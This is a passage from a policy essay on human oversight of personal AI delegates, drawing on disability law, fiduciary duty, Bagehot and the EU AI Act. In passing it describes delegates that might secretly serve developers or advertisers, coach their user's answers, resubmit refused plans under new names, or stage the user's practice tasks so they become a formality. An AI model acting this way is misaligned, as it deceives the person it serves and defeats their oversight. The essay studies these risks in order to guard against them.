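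Critics think the committee went too far. Freeman and colleagues (2015) warned in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights* that a ban on substituted decisions could leave people with severe mental illness untreated in a crisis. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has argued that a person's will, meaning their lasting commitments, can conflict with their preferences at the moment, and that others may sometimes intervene to protect the will from those preferences. The committee's phrase does not settle which should take priority. Canada and Australia declared that they read Article 12 as allowing substituted decisions in some circumstances. Berlin's complaint also applies, because someone else still decides for a silent woman even when they follow the best interpretation of her wishes.

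A delegate that acts on predicted wishes already follows something like the committee's standard. But the committee allows this only when nobody can establish what the person wants, and Ruth's delegate can usually ask her. The committee's broader principle, that needing help to understand a decision is no reason to lose the right to make it, also applies to delegates. If a man keeps that right even though his sister understands money far better than he does, Ruth's delegate isn't entitled to decide for her just because it understands more. The comparison is weaker for abuse, because the man's bank, his friends or a court can understand what his sister is doing, but may not be able to understand what a delegate is doing.

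Whether people with supporters make more of their own decisions is still uncertain. In a South Australian pilot that began in 2010, 26 people made support agreements, and a Massachusetts pilot a few years later had nine participants. Evaluators of both reported that participants became more confident and took more part in decisions about their lives. But the participants were small groups of volunteers, the evidence came mostly from interviews, and neither pilot had a proper comparison group, so the results can't show how many decisions people would have made without support. *Supported Decision-Making: A Viable Alternative to Guardianship?* (Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell, 2013) found little evidence about how support works in practice and warned that supporters could end up making the decisions themselves. The records would still list those decisions as the person's own.

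### What fiduciary duties presume

A trustee manages property for a beneficiary, and an agent acts for a principal. Both are fiduciaries, so they must be loyal. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took the new lease for himself. The court still made him hand over the lease and the profits. The rule is strict because a court can't easily tell how hard a trustee in that position tried on the child's behalf.

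The child did not have to understand leases, because somebody else could go to court for him. A duty of loyalty can therefore protect people who know very little, if someone discovers the breach. Breaches are harder to discover when the helper is an AI agent. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, describe "shadow principals", such as developers and advertisers, whose interests an agent may serve while its user believes it serves only the user. They expect some advertisers to move their budgets from websites to AI developers as agents take over browsing. They also point out that the better an agent serves people, the more they trust it and the more vulnerable they are if it acts against their interests.

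Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, a principal's consent to a conflict of interest counts only if the agent has acted in good faith, disclosed the facts that would matter to the principal and dealt fairly. The consent must also cover a specific act, or a type of act that the principal could reasonably expect. If a human agent took a cut of Ruth's purchases, as Meta plans to do with Muse, a sentence deep in the terms of service might not be enough to establish her consent. But the *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as an agent. The duty would therefore have to fall on the company that supplies the delegate, and it is unsettled how much loyalty such a company owes its users.

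Doctors have a similar duty to explain. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a doctor had not told a pregnant woman with diabetes about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant, or that the doctor should know this patient would think significant. It added that doctors don't fulfil this duty by bombarding patients with technical information or routinely demanding a signature.

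The law also bars helpers from making some decisions, even if they would choose well. In England, nobody can consent to marriage or sexual relations for an adult who lacks capacity, or use a power under the Mental Capacity Act to vote on that adult's behalf. Trustees may hire someone to invest a trust's money but, in most private trusts, may not let that person decide which beneficiaries receive it.

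| Rule | What it presumes about the principal | If the delegate knows far more |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | That the principal, or someone acting for them, can detect a breach | It still protects Ruth if an outsider can inspect the delegate |
| Disclosure | That the principal can use the facts | She can use "we earn 2% of this sale", but not a thousand pages of reasoning |
| Informed consent | That the principal can weigh the risks and alternatives | It works where the choice depends on her values and fails where it depends on the analysis |
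| Acts that nobody else may perform | Only that the principal can form a wish and express it | It still applies, though the delegate may shape the wish |

Under the older law of agency, an agent's authority normally ended when the principal lost mental capacity, because the principal could no longer supervise the agent. Legislatures later created powers of attorney that continue after that point, with courts or public officials able to step in. Competent people are still expected to watch their own agents. This would leave a gap for Ruth, who can't supervise her delegate but is legally competent, so no court would appoint anyone to watch it for her.

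### The monarch who signs everything

Walter Bagehot described a ruler in a comparable position in *The English Constitution* (1867). Every law needed Queen Victoria's assent, but no monarch had refused it since 1708, and Bagehot wrote that she would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses of Parliament sent it to her. She kept "the right to be consulted, the right to encourage, the right to warn," and Bagehot thought a wise king would want no others. Such a king would tell a minister that the decision was the minister's to make, explain what was wrong with it, and then support it. After a long reign he would have seen more governments than any minister, so his warning could change a minister's mind.

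If Ruth approves everything her delegate proposes, she has the formal authority of a constitutional monarch but perhaps less influence. A monarch gains experience as ministers come and go, but Ruth's delegate stays for decades and remembers more than she does. Ministers also answer to Parliament, whereas the delegate answers to Ruth and to the company that runs it. Her warnings would matter mainly when they gave the delegate new information about her wishes, and a delegate that predicted her well would seldom need them.

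Bagehot's three rights suit the delegate better. If it advises Ruth and then obeys her, it can encourage and warn while she governs. As long as they agree, this looks identical to an arrangement in which the delegate governs and she only assents. The difference shows when she refuses a proposal after hearing the case for it. If her refusal holds, and the delegate doesn't bring the same plan back under another name, she has more power than a monarch who can only assent.

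### Five rules for delegates

Legislators or companies could turn this experience into rules. One is that a delegate's authority should expire. Colombia's Law 1996 of 2019 limits support agreements for disabled people to five years, and Spain's courts must normally review the support measures they order at least every three years. Ruth could give her delegate authority over investments until March and over medical appointments until June, so that she would not have to reconsider everything at once.

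Expiry becomes a formality if renewal is automatic. For example, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the European Commission certain rule-making powers for five years, then tacitly extends them for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. Those institutions have staff to read the report that the Commission must write beforehand, but Ruth might never open her renewal notice. Making her mandates lapse unless she renews them is also risky. On the Internet Computer, voter participation fell when many delegations ended. If Ruth's delegate lost all authority the day before her mortgage payment, she would renew in a hurry. It would be better for the delegate to keep only minimal powers, such as paying existing bills, and hold new investments for her approval.

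Renewed consent deals with changes that happen before an expiry date. Ruth agreed to a particular delegate, run by a particular company and paid for in a certain way. If the company sold it, replaced the underlying model or began taking commissions, her earlier agreement would no longer cover what she was getting. The company should then have to ask again, and let her keep the old terms or leave with her records. People click through new terms every week, so Ruth could easily agree without understanding the change. Doctors sometimes check a patient's understanding by asking the patient to explain the treatment back. Ruth could likewise have to explain in her own words what more the delegate will be able to do. She would explain it to someone other than the delegate, because the delegate could coach her through the answer.

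Some designs already include a list of reserved decisions as a setting, but a legal list could also bind other people. A registrar won't marry Ruth on her delegate's word. The law could similarly require a hospital to hear from her directly before non-emergency surgery, and a buyer's lawyer to do so before she sells her flat. The delegate then couldn't complete the act alone, even if it misread its instructions. The list should be short, because a long one would bring back the pile of approvals she can't examine. As with the setting, the delegate could still settle the matter beforehand, for instance by booking the removal van before Ruth sees the lawyer.

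English banking law has a precedent for independent advice. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), the House of Lords considered wives who had offered their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. A bank that wants to rely on such an agreement should normally get confirmation that a solicitor has explained it to the wife. The solicitor must meet her without her husband, describe the risks in plain language and make clear that she has a choice. The procedure suits delegates because the wife may find it hard to judge the deal with her husband in the room, even if he is honest.

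The bank needs the solicitor's confirmation more than it needs the wife to have thought hard, so the meeting can become little more than signing a form. A human adviser to Ruth might also not understand the delegate's plan, and an AI adviser might share the delegate's blind spots. Either could still ask questions that don't require matching the delegate's ability, such as who earns money from the plan, whether Ruth can undo it, and whether it fits what she said she wanted before the delegate proposed it. The adviser should see the delegate's log as well as its summary, and should earn the same fee if Ruth refuses the plan.

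The last rule is that people should regularly practise without their delegates. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, because continuous use of automation could weaken their skills. Ruth could do every tenth weekly food shop herself, or about five a year. She would also have recent results to compare with the delegate's, which people need to take a decision back. Mortgages come up too rarely for this, but she could practise on old cases. An adviser would give her the options from a decision the delegate made last year, and she would choose before learning what the delegate had picked.

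The principal's practice becomes a formality if the delegate fills the cupboards beforehand or schedules her turn for a week when nothing can go wrong. An outsider should pick the time, or it should be random. Practice can't make her a match for a delegate that outthinks her, but she can keep some sense of what the choices involve and the ability to manage for a month if she dismisses the delegate.

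### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but only if the Act classes those systems as high-risk. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people responsible must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it safely. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

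These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. Regulation 2026/1744 moved the date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. These uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The duties will apply to high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

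The rule would also do little about Ruth's own delegate. It centres on the "deployer", the person or organisation using a system, and the European Commission's *Recital 13* excludes anyone using AI in a personal, non-professional activity. If the hospital used a high-risk system to rank applicants, its staff would have to be able to overrule how it ranked Ruth. But when her delegate decides which jobs to show her, she is not a deployer, and a general-purpose delegate does not clearly belong on the high-risk list. Article 14 therefore protects her mainly from other people's AI systems. The Act's separate ban on harmful manipulation could still apply to her delegate, but only in serious cases.

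On November 16, 2026, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group called for stronger protection in a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough. Under their proposal, low-risk uses could develop faster, but uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse would need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that make them. The statement is advice and changes no law. Judging uses by autonomy and reversibility would suit personal delegates better than listing sectors, because selling Ruth's flat is hard to undo whether or not housing is on the list.

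DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) argues that such a promise can fail to specify whose agency it protects. In its hypothetical example, a housing clerk has 40 minutes to check an AI system's ranking of 200 applicants, or 12 seconds for each. The clerk may move any name but can't see what the ranking left out, and the applicants have no say.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green makes a more systematic case against relying on people like this clerk. Of the 41 policies he examined, some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials be able to overrule it, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They defer to bad advice, and when they do overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. The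 policies can also do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and shifting the blame for its errors to the official who was supposed to catch them. Article 14's reference to automation bias doesn't answer Green's objection, since people who know about the bias can still have it.

Green would put the burden on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would also need the power to review the agency's case and reject it before the algorithm was adopted.

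This critique concerns officials who check decisions about other people. Ruth's delegate makes decisions about her own life, so her involvement can have value even if she catches few errors. Green's findings are therefore no reason to take reserved decisions away from her, but they do count against companies that treat her approval as a safeguard. A version of Green's proposal would require a company to show before launch how many harmful actions its users stop. In Anthropic's trial, users stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands.
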